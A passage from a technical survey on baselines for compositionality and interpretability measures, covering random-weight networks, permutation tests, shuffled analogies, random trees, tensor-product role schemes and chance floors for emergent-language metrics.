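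This result probably comes from averaging random word vectors. Before training, a transformer's attention is almost uniform, so the first token's vector takes in roughly the average of the sentence's word vectors. Sentences about the same concepts share words, so their vectors deviate from the common mean in similar directions. These deviations are tiny compared with the mean but large enough for retrieval.

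Andreas's visual-concept network also had a low TRE at the start of training, because its representations barely differed. Over ten training runs, Andreas found a correlation of 0.70 between TRE and mutual information, which measures how much a representation reveals about the input that produced it.

The experiment tested the idea that networks first learn to reduce their errors and later compress their representations by discarding irrelevant detail. Andreas interprets the late fall in TRE as consistent with compression producing a compositional code. However, mutual information falls in the same phase (correlation 0.71), so some of the late fall in TRE may have the same cause as the low values at the start. The networks ended with an accuracy of about 75%, so their representations cannot have collapsed completely. Permuting the attributes at every checkpoint would help separate these explanations,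 because a fall due only to shrinking differences between representations would also appear with permuted attributes.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

A sparse autoencoder finds its own parts instead of fitting vectors to parts an experimenter has chosen. Researchers often judge its latents, the directions it has learned, by whether they respond to something a person could describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents meet this criterion only when the network is trained. They trained separate autoencoders on trained and randomized versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

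For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe each latent from text that activated it. Llama then judged whether the marked tokens in a passage fitted the description. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For models with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations from trained and randomized models about equally well.

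Scores did drop to near chance in one control, which shows that the test can detect a lack of structure. Heap and colleagues kept a trained model but replaced its word vectors with fresh random noise at every occurrence, so the same word never had the same vector twice. A network with random weights avoids this drop because it still gives "dog" a consistent vector.

Random weights preserve sparse structure for the same reason they preserve additive structure. Suppose an input is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random linear layer maps it to $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the feature directions but not $z$. An autoencoder may therefore recover those features from the output even though the layer has learned nothing. In simulations, a random two-layer network also made unstructured Gaussian inputs easier to describe sparsely, so random networks may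 create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

What did separate the models was how many different tokens activated a latent. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero for a latent that responds to one token and $\log 8$ for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise, which suggests that most of their latents simply detected one or a few words. Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the model with noisy word vectors also had high entropy. A latent that responds to many words is interesting only if those words have something in common.

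The overlap isn't universal. In the smallest Pythia models, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers and a study of chess models each found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because a rare concept in language often comes with a rare word, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, June 2026) reached a seemingly opposite result with another measure, which uses only whether each dimension of a model's activations is positive or negative. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, the study compared how often each dimension was positive for the concept's words and for the rest of the vocabulary. If the two frequencies differ by $\Delta$, the dimension scores $(1 + |\Delta|)/2$, and the concept gets the score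 of its highest-scoring dimension.

| Model | Random weights | Trained | Concepts above 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities among the inputs that survive random projection, but chance is enough to explain two of the three. With 50 words per concept, the frequency of positive values varies by about 0.07 through sampling alone. The largest deviation across the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen's activations is about 0.26, which gives a score of 0.63. When Nalagatla and colleagues tested random sets of 50 words on the trained models, the upper end of the chance range was 0.63 to 0.65. The random Qwen and Gemma models score below that, so only Mistral's 0.679 may partly reflect similarities among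 the inputs.

These results are compatible with the Pythia experiments because an untrained network scores well on measures that word identity can satisfy and poorly on those that depend on relations between words. A latent can detect the word "dog" if that word has a consistent vector, but a dimension can separate animals from everything else only if "dog", "cat" and "horse" have something in common. In an untrained model, they do not. Random weights can also spread a shared property over all dimensions, so that distances between vectors would still reveal it but the sign of any single dimension would not.

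In another example from the paper, Nalagatla and colleagues plotted the values of all dimensions across the layers and found a banded diamond lattice. Randomly initialized language, vision and audio models produced the lattice too, so training had not created it, though it had changed details such as its symmetry.

### Choosing what to randomize

"Untrained" can mean several things, and the alternatives remove different ingredients.

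| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at initialization | Architecture and inputs | Everything learned, including changes in the size of the weights |
| Random weights with matched scale | Also the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The learned arrangement of the weights |
| Matched scale with trained word vectors | Also what the model learned about individual words | What the layers in between learned |
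| Raw inputs | The data | The network |
| Permuted inputs | Architecture and training task | The match between parts and tokens |

Heap and colleagues ran the first three. On several measures, the models with matched scale resembled trained models more than the models at initialization did, especially at larger sizes. This is probably because weights change in size during training, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A comparison with initial weights therefore mixes what a network has learned with how large its weights have become. Matching the scale removes much of the difference in size, so it is the better test of whether the arrangement of the weights matters.

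All of these baselines involve some training if the measurement has parameters to fit. Linear classifiers, sparse autoencoders and the masks that select subnetworks are all fitted to the random network. Their flexibility contributes to the null score, so a fair comparison fits them from scratch to each network with the same data and settings, as Uselis and colleagues did with their classifiers.

A baseline that keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes the later layers can show whether those layers contributed anything, but not whether the structure came from training at all. Training has already moved "dog" close to "cat", and random layers will pass on that similarity. Guo and colleagues provide a related comparison for SBERT, a trained sentence encoder with six layers. Before the first layer, a sentence's representation is little more than an average of word vectors, and the true vector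 was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% of the time. This figure peaked at 66% after the fourth layer and fell back to 59% at the output. Most of what retrieval detects was therefore available before the network combined words in any way beyond averaging.

For images, the corresponding baseline is the pixels themselves. Xie and colleagues used groups of four scenes, $A$ to $D$, made of simple rendered objects. Scene $B$ is scene $A$ with, say, two blue cubes added, and $D$ is $C$ with the same two cubes added in the same places. An additive representation $z$ should satisfy $z_B - z_A + z_C = z_D$. The score is one minus the ratio of the error in this equation to the average error when a random image replaces $D$.

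If no objects overlap, the cubes change the same pixels in both scenes, so the equation holds for the raw images, apart from details such as shadows. Pixels scored 97% on such scenes. Xie and colleagues therefore selected 1,600 test cases in which objects strongly occlude one another, but pixels still scored 75%. On a second version of the score, which requires only that the two changes point in the same direction, pixels scored 73% without occlusion and 36% with it.

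Slot Attention and IODINE, two networks designed to represent each object in a separate "slot", scored only 49% and 48% on the occluded scenes, even though Slot Attention had scored 96% on the usual test of how well a network divides an image into objects. Slot Attention scored low partly because it often gave one object two slots. Removing the duplicates raised its score to 61%, and also removing slots that the network's image decoder did not use raised it to 77%, just above the score for the pixels. The slots contained the information, but putting it into additive form required access to the decoder.

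A network can score below the pixel baseline and still have learned something, because pixels are additive without identifying any objects. Xie and colleagues add a test that penalizes a network for copying the additivity of its input. They compute $B - A + C$ in pixels, which gives an image that looks wrong wherever objects overlap, and check that this image fits the network's representation worse than the true scene $D$ does. Slot Attention and IODINE passed, while ordinary autoencoders did not.

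The most informative baseline is a network trained on a different input format. Trager and colleagues trained a small transformer with 2.7 million parameters to predict a third number from two others, each between 1 and 10. In the standard version, the two input numbers are separate tokens and are independent of each other once the third is known. Theory then predicts that the representations of the 100 pairs will be additive, at least in the directions that affect the output. The trained network's representations were additive, but those of the network with random weights were roughly additive too.

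Trager and colleagues then scrambled the 100 pairs before giving them to the network, so that (3, 7) might become (9, 2). The task was the same, but individual tokens no longer corresponded to the original numbers. A representation that is additive in the tokens should now be additive in the original numbers only to the degree expected from shuffled labels, an R² of 18/99, or 0.18. The additive structure was missing at initialization and emerged during training. This is much stronger evidence of learning than a high score in the standard version, because the structure could not have come from the input.

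They also kept the two tokens separate but removed the independence from the data. This time the network started out roughly additive, and training destroyed that structure. Whether additivity survived training in the standard version therefore depended on the data. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one in that version would give a difference near zero, which would not show this dependence.

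## What does comparison with shuffled labels or wrong structures show?

Comparison with shuffled labels tests whether a network's vectors are related to the proposed parts at all, whatever the source of that relation. This baseline is easy to beat, so the main difficulty is choosing a more demanding one.

### A permutation test, step by step

Put the labels in an attribute matrix, with one row per item, one column per attribute, and a 1 wherever an item has the attribute. The test then runs as follows:

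1. Fit the measurement to the real pairing of rows and vectors, and record the score.
2. Shuffle the rows, so that each item receives the complete set of labels of a randomly chosen item.
3. Refit the measurement from scratch and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $m$ times, and count the number $b$ of shuffles that score at least as well as the real pairing.
5. Compute

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

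The added ones in $(b+1)/(m+1)$ count the real pairing as one of the possible arrangements. If the labels are unrelated to the vectors, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ scores, so it lands among the best $b+1$ with probability $(b+1)/(m+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the real pairing. Many programs compute $b/m$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2016), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, estimate that most published permutation p-values are too low by about $1/m$. A zero is especially harmful when a study includes many tests, because the usual corrections multiply each p-value, which leaves a zero unchanged.

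With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. A result of "p < 0.01" from 100 shuffles therefore means only that no shuffle matched the real score, and doesn't show how large the gap was. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which compares representations of texts and videos, uses 1,000 shuffles and reports that its lowest possible p-value is 1/1001.

The grid of coloured shapes has only 60 possible arrangements, few enough to try them all. Three reach an R² of 0.90, so the exact p-value for this table, which is perfectly additive except for one cell, is 3/60, or 0.05.

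On a large 10×10×10 grid, by contrast, shuffled labels average an R² of only 0.03, with very little spread. A representation with an R² of 0.20 would therefore pass the test easily, even though 80% of its variation is not additive. The test can reject the hypothesis that labels and vectors are unrelated, but it can't establish that addition describes the relation well.

### Sentences, layers, film viewers and words

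Guo and colleagues applied this test to their held-out predictions for the 90 combinations of concepts in sentences. The vector for each combination is an average over all sentences that mention those concepts. These averages should be more additive than the vectors for single sentences, because averaging cancels out much of the variation that the concepts do not explain.

As in the BERT comparison, the share of possible gain is the gap between the two cosines divided by one minus the permuted cosine. The permuted figures are averages over 100 shuffles.

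| Encoder | Cosine, real | Cosine, permuted | Gap | Share of possible gain | True vector in nearest five, real | Same, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

All three encoders beat every shuffle, but their ranking depends on the measure. Llama has the highest raw cosine and the largest share of the possible gain, but the smallest gap and the lowest retrieval score. Guo and colleagues conclude from the gap and the retrieval score that Llama improves less on its permuted baseline. With only 90 combinations, however, each retrieval score has a sampling error of about 0.05, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.59 may be due to chance.

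The permuted retrieval scores are slightly below the 0.056 expected from guessing, probably because items are held out. Removing a vector shifts the average of the others away from it, so a prediction that is only noise around that average tends to be slightly too far from its target.

The choice of scale matters more when Guo and colleagues compare the layers of SBERT:

| Layer | Cosine, real | Cosine, permuted | Gap | Share of possible gain | True vector in nearest five |
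|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 6 (output) | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

They report that compositionality drops abruptly at the last layer, where the raw cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the permuted cosine falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between the two grows from 0.11 to 0.29. Measured by this gap, compositionality increases at the last layer.

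That reversal is also partly an artifact. At layer 5 the gap could not have exceeded 0.17, because the permuted cosine was 0.83. The share of the possible gain, which Guo and colleagues give in an appendix, falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and retrieval falls from 0.62 to 0.59. Most plausibly, additivity declines mildly while the sentence vectors lose much of the component they all share, and that loss accounts for most of the drop in the raw cosine.

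The p-values for these layers also need care because seven layers and three measures make 21 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, would raise the smallest possible p-value from 1/101 to 0.21. This is no reason to doubt a retrieval rate of 0.59 against 0.04, but subtler differences would need thousands of shuffles.

The results for film viewers are more convincing than those for sentences. Guo and colleagues learned a vector for each of 6,040 users from their film ratings alone, then averaged the vectors within 14 groups defined by gender and age. The predicted vectors for held-out groups had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true vectors, and the true vector was the nearest one to the prediction 94% of the time.

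The second figure is hard to reach without additive structure. Suppose the held-out group is women aged 25 to 34. The only other data on that age group come from men, so the prediction is the men's vector plus the average difference between women and men at other ages. If that difference were inconsistent across ages, the vector nearest the prediction would usually be the men's.

For word2vec vectors, the effect is real but small. Guo and colleagues decomposed 278 words, such as "weightily" and "weightiness", into vectors for roots and suffixes. The squared error on held-out words was 39.85, only 9% below the best shuffled result of 43.91, and the cosine was 0.44. They acknowledge that the decomposition misses a fair amount of the information in the vectors.

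### What a full shuffle leaves open

A full shuffle breaks every link between items and labels at once, so any single link is enough for the real labels to score higher than the shuffled ones. For example, "weightily" and "weightiness" share a root, and their vectors may be similar for that reason alone. The real labels would then score higher even if no suffix had a consistent effect.

The sentences have the same problem with shared words, which probably explain why untrained BERT beat shuffled labels in retrieval. Training may not remove the problem. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that SBERT vectors of simple sentences decompose into vectors for the subject, verb and object, so a sum of word vectors could be mistaken for a sum of concept vectors.

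A restricted shuffle breaks only the link of interest and leaves the unwanted one in place. In the coloured-shapes example, one can swap "circle" and "square" within a colour while keeping every colour label. Colour then accounts for 70% of the variation in every arrangement. If arrangements that differ only in the shapes' names count as one, there are four, with R² values of 0.72, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.90. The real arrangement has the highest value, but with only four arrangements the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. The full shuffle's p-value of 0.05 was therefore very weak evidence about shape. Because a restricted shuffle allows fewer arrangements, the test needs more items.

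Different shuffles support different conclusions:

| What to shuffle | What stays the same | What a better real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Each label column separately | How often each label occurs | Little, since the real labels may differ from shuffled ones just by occurring together |
| Whole rows of labels | Also which labels occur together | Vectors and labels are related somehow |
| One attribute, among items that agree on the others | Also every effect of the other attributes | This attribute matters beyond the others |
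| Rows, among items with the same surface feature | The link between that feature and the labels | The relation goes beyond that feature |

The tests in the last two rows require the experimenter to name the alternative explanation in advance. If the shuffle holds the wrong surface feature fixed, the test will reject its null because of a surface feature it failed to control for, not because of compositional structure.

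In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether DINOv3, a family of vision models trained on images without captions, gives similar vectors to pictures of written words with related meanings. Because words with similar spelling also look similar, the researchers sorted nouns and brand names into clusters by spelling and shuffled the category labels only among words of similar length.

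To compare models, Gjølbye and colleagues shuffled labels only among words of equal length. Every pair of models agreed more than expected under this null, including pairs with no sign of shared meaning. MAE, an image-only model like DINOv3, grouped words by meaning no better than an untrained network. Yet the largest MAE agreed more with SigLIP2, which is trained on captioned images, than the largest DINOv3 did (0.54 against 0.48, on a score that compares all pairwise similarities). Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this agreement largely to how the words look, and concede that equal length does not control for every shared property of word form.

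The evidence from countries and capitals is stronger. The two largest DINOv3 models placed the capital among the ten nearest of 1,560 words and pseudowords for 60% of countries, compared with 2% for an untrained network. Letter overlap can't explain this, because it was about the same for country-capital pairs as for random pairs of matched length.

Designing the stimuli around the null gives tighter control. *A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses families of four sentences in which one character either performs or undergoes an action, and comes either first or second. Each family's score is the difference between the two roles, averaged over the two positions. Swapping the role labels within a family only flips the sign of its score, so the permutation test flips signs at random. Ten families allow 1,024 sign patterns, all with the same words in the same positions,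 so neither vocabulary nor word order can explain a score that exceeds them.

### Shuffled analogy pairs

Word analogies show how much of the apparent evidence for compositionality a restricted shuffle can remove. If Paris − France points in the same direction as Beijing − China, that direction may represent "capital of". But Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, pointed out that such differences, or offsets, can also be parallel because words of the same type cluster together. If country names cluster around a point $c$ and capitals around a point $k$, every offset is $k - c$ plus some noise, so the mismatched pair Beijing − France is about as parallel to the rest as Paris − France.

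They measured the average cosine between offsets for 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, using word2vec. Then they rebuilt the pairs in ways that preserved less and less:

| Average cosine between offsets | Inflection (plurals, tenses) | Derivation (added prefixes or suffixes) | World knowledge (capitals, animal sounds) | Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
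| Same words, shuffled partners | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| First and second words from different relations of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the parallelism in the world knowledge pairs comes from where the categories lie in the vector space. The real pairs had an average cosine of 0.198, compared with zero when both words were random. But the average was still 0.170 when each country was paired with another country's capital, and mismatched categories scored higher than the real pairs.

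Fournier and colleagues define a pairing consistency score as the probability that the offsets between two real word pairs are more parallel than two offsets from the same words with shuffled partners. Chance is 0.5. Word2vec scored 0.85 on inflection, 0.68 on derivation, 0.56 on world knowledge and 0.54 on word meaning. Its vectors encode grammatical relations as directions, but there is only weak evidence that they encode "capital of", the textbook example, this way.

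This control also changes which vectors look best. The standard analogy test adds Paris − France to China and checks whether Beijing is the nearest word, excluding the three words in the question. Word2vec beat Numberbatch, whose vectors draw on a database of common knowledge, on all four types of relation in that test, but Numberbatch scored higher on all four for pairing consistency. Pairs whose words are already close together do better on the standard test, which helps explain why word2vec's accuracy on inflection fell from 69% to 10% when the words in the question were allowed as answers.

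The same caution applies to the DINOv3 result. Gjølbye and colleagues found consistent offsets from countries to capitals, but using the offset to find a capital worked no better than starting from the country alone.

### Random trees

Shuffling changes which labels an item gets, while a wrong-structure control changes how the item's parts fit together.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, used random groupings of a sentence's words as a baseline. If a network builds up sentences phrase by phrase, its representation of "red apples" should not depend on the rest of the sentence. They therefore computed each phrase's vector twice, once normally and once while restricting attention to the words inside the phrase, and took the distance between the two. Adding up these distances over all phrases in a tree $T$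 gives a cost $C(T)$, and a search finds the tree $\hat T$ with the lowest cost it can. The score for a sentence is

$$t = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[C(T)\big] - C(\hat T),$$

where the first term is the average cost of random trees. Without it, a network that ignored context altogether would look perfectly tree-like, because every tree would cost nothing.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on three tasks, such as translating questions about US geography into logical formulas. Seven of eight encoders became more tree-like during training, and on two of the tasks their trees also came to resemble the correct parses. Of five networks trained instead to fill in masked words, only two became more tree-like, and none moved towards the correct parses.

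The random-tree baseline compares a selected tree with unselected ones, so a positive score is almost guaranteed. A ten-word sentence has 4,862 possible binary trees, and the best-fitting one will fit better than the average even if the trees differ only by noise. The score's rise during training is better evidence, but it could reflect a wider spread in how well the trees fit rather than a better tree. Running the same search on an encoder with no tree structure would show how much the selection contributes to the score.

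A second experiment by Murty and colleagues avoids much of this problem. They added noise to one word and measured how far another word's vector moved, comparing pairs of words in the same phrase with pairs the same distance apart that crossed a phrase boundary. In six of eight models, the noise had a larger effect within a phrase. When the phrases came from random trees, the effects within and across phrases were similar. Because the distances were equal, proximity alone doesn't explain the difference found in the six models.

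### Rival role schemes

Trees show which words belong together. A simpler question is whether a vector records the order of its parts at all. The natural baseline for this is a bag of words, the sum of one vector per word, which ignores word order.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, compared it with several accounts of order. Each part, or filler, has a vector $f_i$, and each position, or role, has a vector $r_i$. The tensor product $f_i \otimes r_i$ is the table of all products of an entry of one with an entry of the other. The model predicts the whole as

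$$\hat f = M\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big),$$

where $M$ is a fitted linear map. Changing the role scheme changes the hypothesis. Roles can count from the left, count from the right or do both (the bidirectional scheme). If all parts have the same role, order drops out and only the bag of words remains.

They fitted each scheme to recurrent networks trained on sequences of up to six digits. In these networks, an encoder turned the sequence into one vector, and a decoder produced the answer from it. To test a scheme, they replaced the encoder's vector with the scheme's prediction and counted how often the unchanged decoder still got the whole answer right.

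| Task | From the left | From the right | Bidirectional | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternate between the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The zeros for bag of words carry little information, because a network that copies sequences correctly must encode their order, so a bag of words was certain to fail. The first two columns are much better evidence. Counting from the left and counting from the right have the same number of free parameters, so flexibility can't explain why one works for copying and the other for reversing. Sorting is a useful check that a bag of words can succeed when order is irrelevant, and it does almost as well there as anything else.

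For the sentence encoders of the time, the bag of words was competitive with structured schemes. McCoy and colleagues divided each scheme's error by its error when fit to random vectors. For InferSent, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this ratio was 19% for the bag of words and 16% for the best structured scheme. The 16% alone would have seemed like strong evidence for structure.

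Tree roles helped more for a sentiment network, lowering the remaining error from 27% to 17%. That network combines words along a tree by design, so the advantage may come more from its architecture than from what it learned. All four encoders showed some sensitivity to word order on carefully matched sentences, which suggests that they represent a sentence as a bag of words with some incomplete structure added.

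*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), the successor study, applies the method to seven large language models. It examines the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence, from which a separately trained decoder can often recover the preceding words. Bidirectional roles approximated these vectors well. For lists, they fit better than a scheme that labels each word by its predecessor, although that scheme has 301 roles and the bidirectional one has 12. For sentences with varied syntax, they fit better than roles based on grammatical function, even though the grammatical roles are the linguistically correct analysis. The vectors mostly record linear order.

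The result was different on six tasks that required OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS to use the structure: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and three kinds of sentence transformation. Roles tailored to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", worked best on all six. When the predictions replaced the model's own vectors for the input, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The tailored schemes had the most roles in five of the six tasks, but size alone is unlikely to explain their success, because larger schemes failed elsewhere.

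A role scheme can fit a network better than another scheme does without describing the network exactly. Bidirectional roles can imitate left-to-right roles by ignoring the right-to-left half of each label, so they would also fit a network that counts only from the left. A scheme can also fit well by learning a separate entry for each pair, such as "C in third place", with no general rule for combining letters and places.

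To rule out such a lookup table, the 2026 study withheld certain pairs of letter and place during fitting, then tested sequences that contained them. Suppose three letters of a sequence are in places where they never appeared during fitting. Without a general rule, the best strategy is to put the familiar letters in their places and guess the order of the other three, which succeeds one time in $3! = 6$. With $n$ unfamiliar pairs the baseline is $1/n!$, which is much stricter than choosing letters at random. The predictions clearly exceeded this baseline for most of the small networks and for the vectors at full stops, but not for a standard transformer trained on the alternating task.

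McCoy and colleagues also ran the test on artificial models whose structure they knew. It succeeded on models that combined letters and places by a rule and failed on models that gave every pair its own unrelated code. Few of the other controls have been checked this way.

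## How do compositionality scores for messages behave on random codes?

Scores for symbolic messages are easier to check than scores for vectors, because you can write a code with a chosen structure and compute its score. A random code gives the metric's floor, the score without structure, and a hand-built compositional code gives its ceiling.

The messages come from communication games in which a sender network observes an object, such as a blue circle, and produces a short string of symbols. A receiver network gets only the string and has to describe the object or pick it out from others. The symbols mean nothing at the start, and training rewards both networks for success. Success doesn't prove that the networks have invented words. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a pair of networks that learned to communicate about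 photographs of some 500 kinds of object, and then did nearly as well with patches of random noise. Their symbols probably conveyed comparisons of shallow visual properties.

### Topographic similarity with four objects

The standard metric is topographic similarity, the correlation between how much objects differ and how much their messages differ. The difference between two objects is usually the number of properties in which they differ. The difference between two messages is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The correlation is normally Spearman's, which uses the ranks of the distances.

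Two codes label the same four objects. Code A assigns aa to the red circle, ab to the red square, ba to the blue circle and bb to the blue square. Code B swaps the last two messages.

| Pair | Object distance | Message distance, code A | Message distance, code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
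| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Code A scores 1 and code B scores −0.5. Of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, eight score 1 and the other sixteen score −0.5, so the average is 0. But one random code in three is perfect, so a perfect score on four objects is very weak evidence that a code isn't random.

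Code B has some structure, because its first letter always gives the colour and only the second letter changes its meaning with the colour. Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases In The Emergence*, use a code of this kind to show that compositionality depends on the choice of properties. Code B is perfectly compositional if the second property is "red circle or blue square" instead of shape. They also trained networks to report two artificial properties, made by randomly regrouping the combinations of colour and shape. Topographic similarity measured against these properties reached 0.87. A low score therefore rules out compositionality only for the properties that the experimenter chose.

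### A floor that depends on the size of the language

Kuciński and colleagues state that if a code randomly assigns a two-letter message to each object, using a five-letter alphabet, its expected topographic similarity is at most 0.2. This seems to conflict with the average of 0 for the four objects.

The whole difference comes from pairing objects with themselves. Kuciński and colleagues draw both members of a pair independently, so with 25 objects one pair in 25 contains the same object twice. Its object distance and message distance are both zero, whatever the code, and this creates a positive correlation. If $p_d$ is the share of pairs at distance $d$ and tied distances get their average rank, their formula for the floor simplifies to

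$$\frac{3p_0(1-p_0)}{1-p_0^3-p_1^3-p_2^3}.$$

For 25 objects, this is 0.16. It falls to 0.10 if ties get the lowest possible rank and rises to 0.20, the figure in the text, if they get the highest.

Without self-pairs, the scores always average 0 over random assignments, but they still vary. On a complete grid of $N$ objects with two properties, their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/(N(N-3))}$. The reasoning is the same as for R² under shuffling. The centred distance tables lie in a space of $N(N-3)/2$ dimensions, and a random assignment is not biased toward any of them.

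| Values per property | Objects | Standard deviation, no self-pairs | Average with self-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 625 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The table assumes an alphabet with as many letters as each property has values. When self-pairs are included, a larger alphabet raises the floor. If the alphabet is so large that no two messages share a letter, every code for 25 objects scores 0.40, because the message distances differ only between self-pairs and all other pairs. Longer messages can lower the floor from 0.16 to about 0.14, because their distances have fewer ties.

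The networks of Kuciński and colleagues described 16 objects, so their floor was nearer 0.23 than 0.2. This doesn't affect their main result, an average topographic similarity of 0.79 without noise in the channel and 0.87 with a moderate amount.

One can also shuffle the messages many times and report a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real score and the shuffled average. A z-score takes the size of the language into account, but it depends on both the strength of the structure and the number of objects. A perfect code gets a z-score of 1.4 on four objects, 17 on 25 and 70 on 100. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) that started with random strings for 27 meanings (three shapes in three colours with three movements) and had each participant learn the language from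 the previous participant's answers. With 27 meanings, the standard deviation of an ordinary correlation under shuffling is at most 0.056. A correlation of 0.11 would therefore be two standard deviations above chance, even though the language would still be almost entirely irregular.

### Metrics based on information

Topographic similarity says little about how a language combines its parts. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, therefore introduced positional disentanglement, which asks whether each position in the message is about a single property. For position $j$, let $a_1$ be the property with the highest mutual information with the letter $s_j$, and $a_2$ the runner-up. Then

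$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1)-I(s_j;a_2)}{H(s_j)},$$

where $L$ is the message length and $H$ is entropy. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement replaces the letter in each position with the number of times each letter occurs, so order doesn't matter.

Mutual information is never negative, so chance can only raise it. In a random code for 100 objects that uses ten letters equally often in each position, the mutual information between a letter and the colour averages 22% of the letter's entropy. Positional disentanglement subtracts the second-highest mutual information from the highest, which removes most of this chance effect, but some remains in small languages. Across the 24 codes for four objects, the score averages 0.67 and never falls below 0.5. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) finds that a variant of the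 bag-of-symbols score is quite high for random languages, because some groups of letters predict a property by chance.

Context independence measures how exclusively letters and property values correspond to each other. For each value, such as blue, it finds the letter that best predicts that value, then multiplies the probability of the letter given blue by the probability of blue given the letter. The score is the average of these products over all values. The highest achievable score can also vary. Kuciński and colleagues used five letters for eight values (four colours and four shapes), so some letters had to stand for more than one value. In the experiment with regrouped properties, context independence was only 0.18 when topographic similarity was 0.87.

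Testing random codes can't reveal every way of getting a high score. In another experiment, Kuciński and colleagues cut the images into small tiles and shuffled them, which made the objects hard to recognize. Without noise in the channel, positional disentanglement was 0.44 and the receiver identified 53% of the objects. With a noise level of 0.10, positional disentanglement rose to 0.97 and accuracy fell to 25%.

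The agents had almost certainly stopped naming one of the two properties. If the first letter gave the colour and the second never changed, the receiver would have to guess among four shapes, so its accuracy would be 25%. Positional disentanglement would be 1, because the metric ignores positions that never vary. Topographic similarity, with self-pairs, would be 0.69, and the observed value was 0.68. A metric that counts how often a letter departs from its usual meaning would give 12, and the observed average was 11.95. A language that names only one of the two properties can therefore score this far above the random baseline.

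Correcting a metric for chance doesn't prevent such problems. Adjusted mutual information compares whole messages $M$ with whole descriptions $D$ in English and subtracts the value expected by chance:

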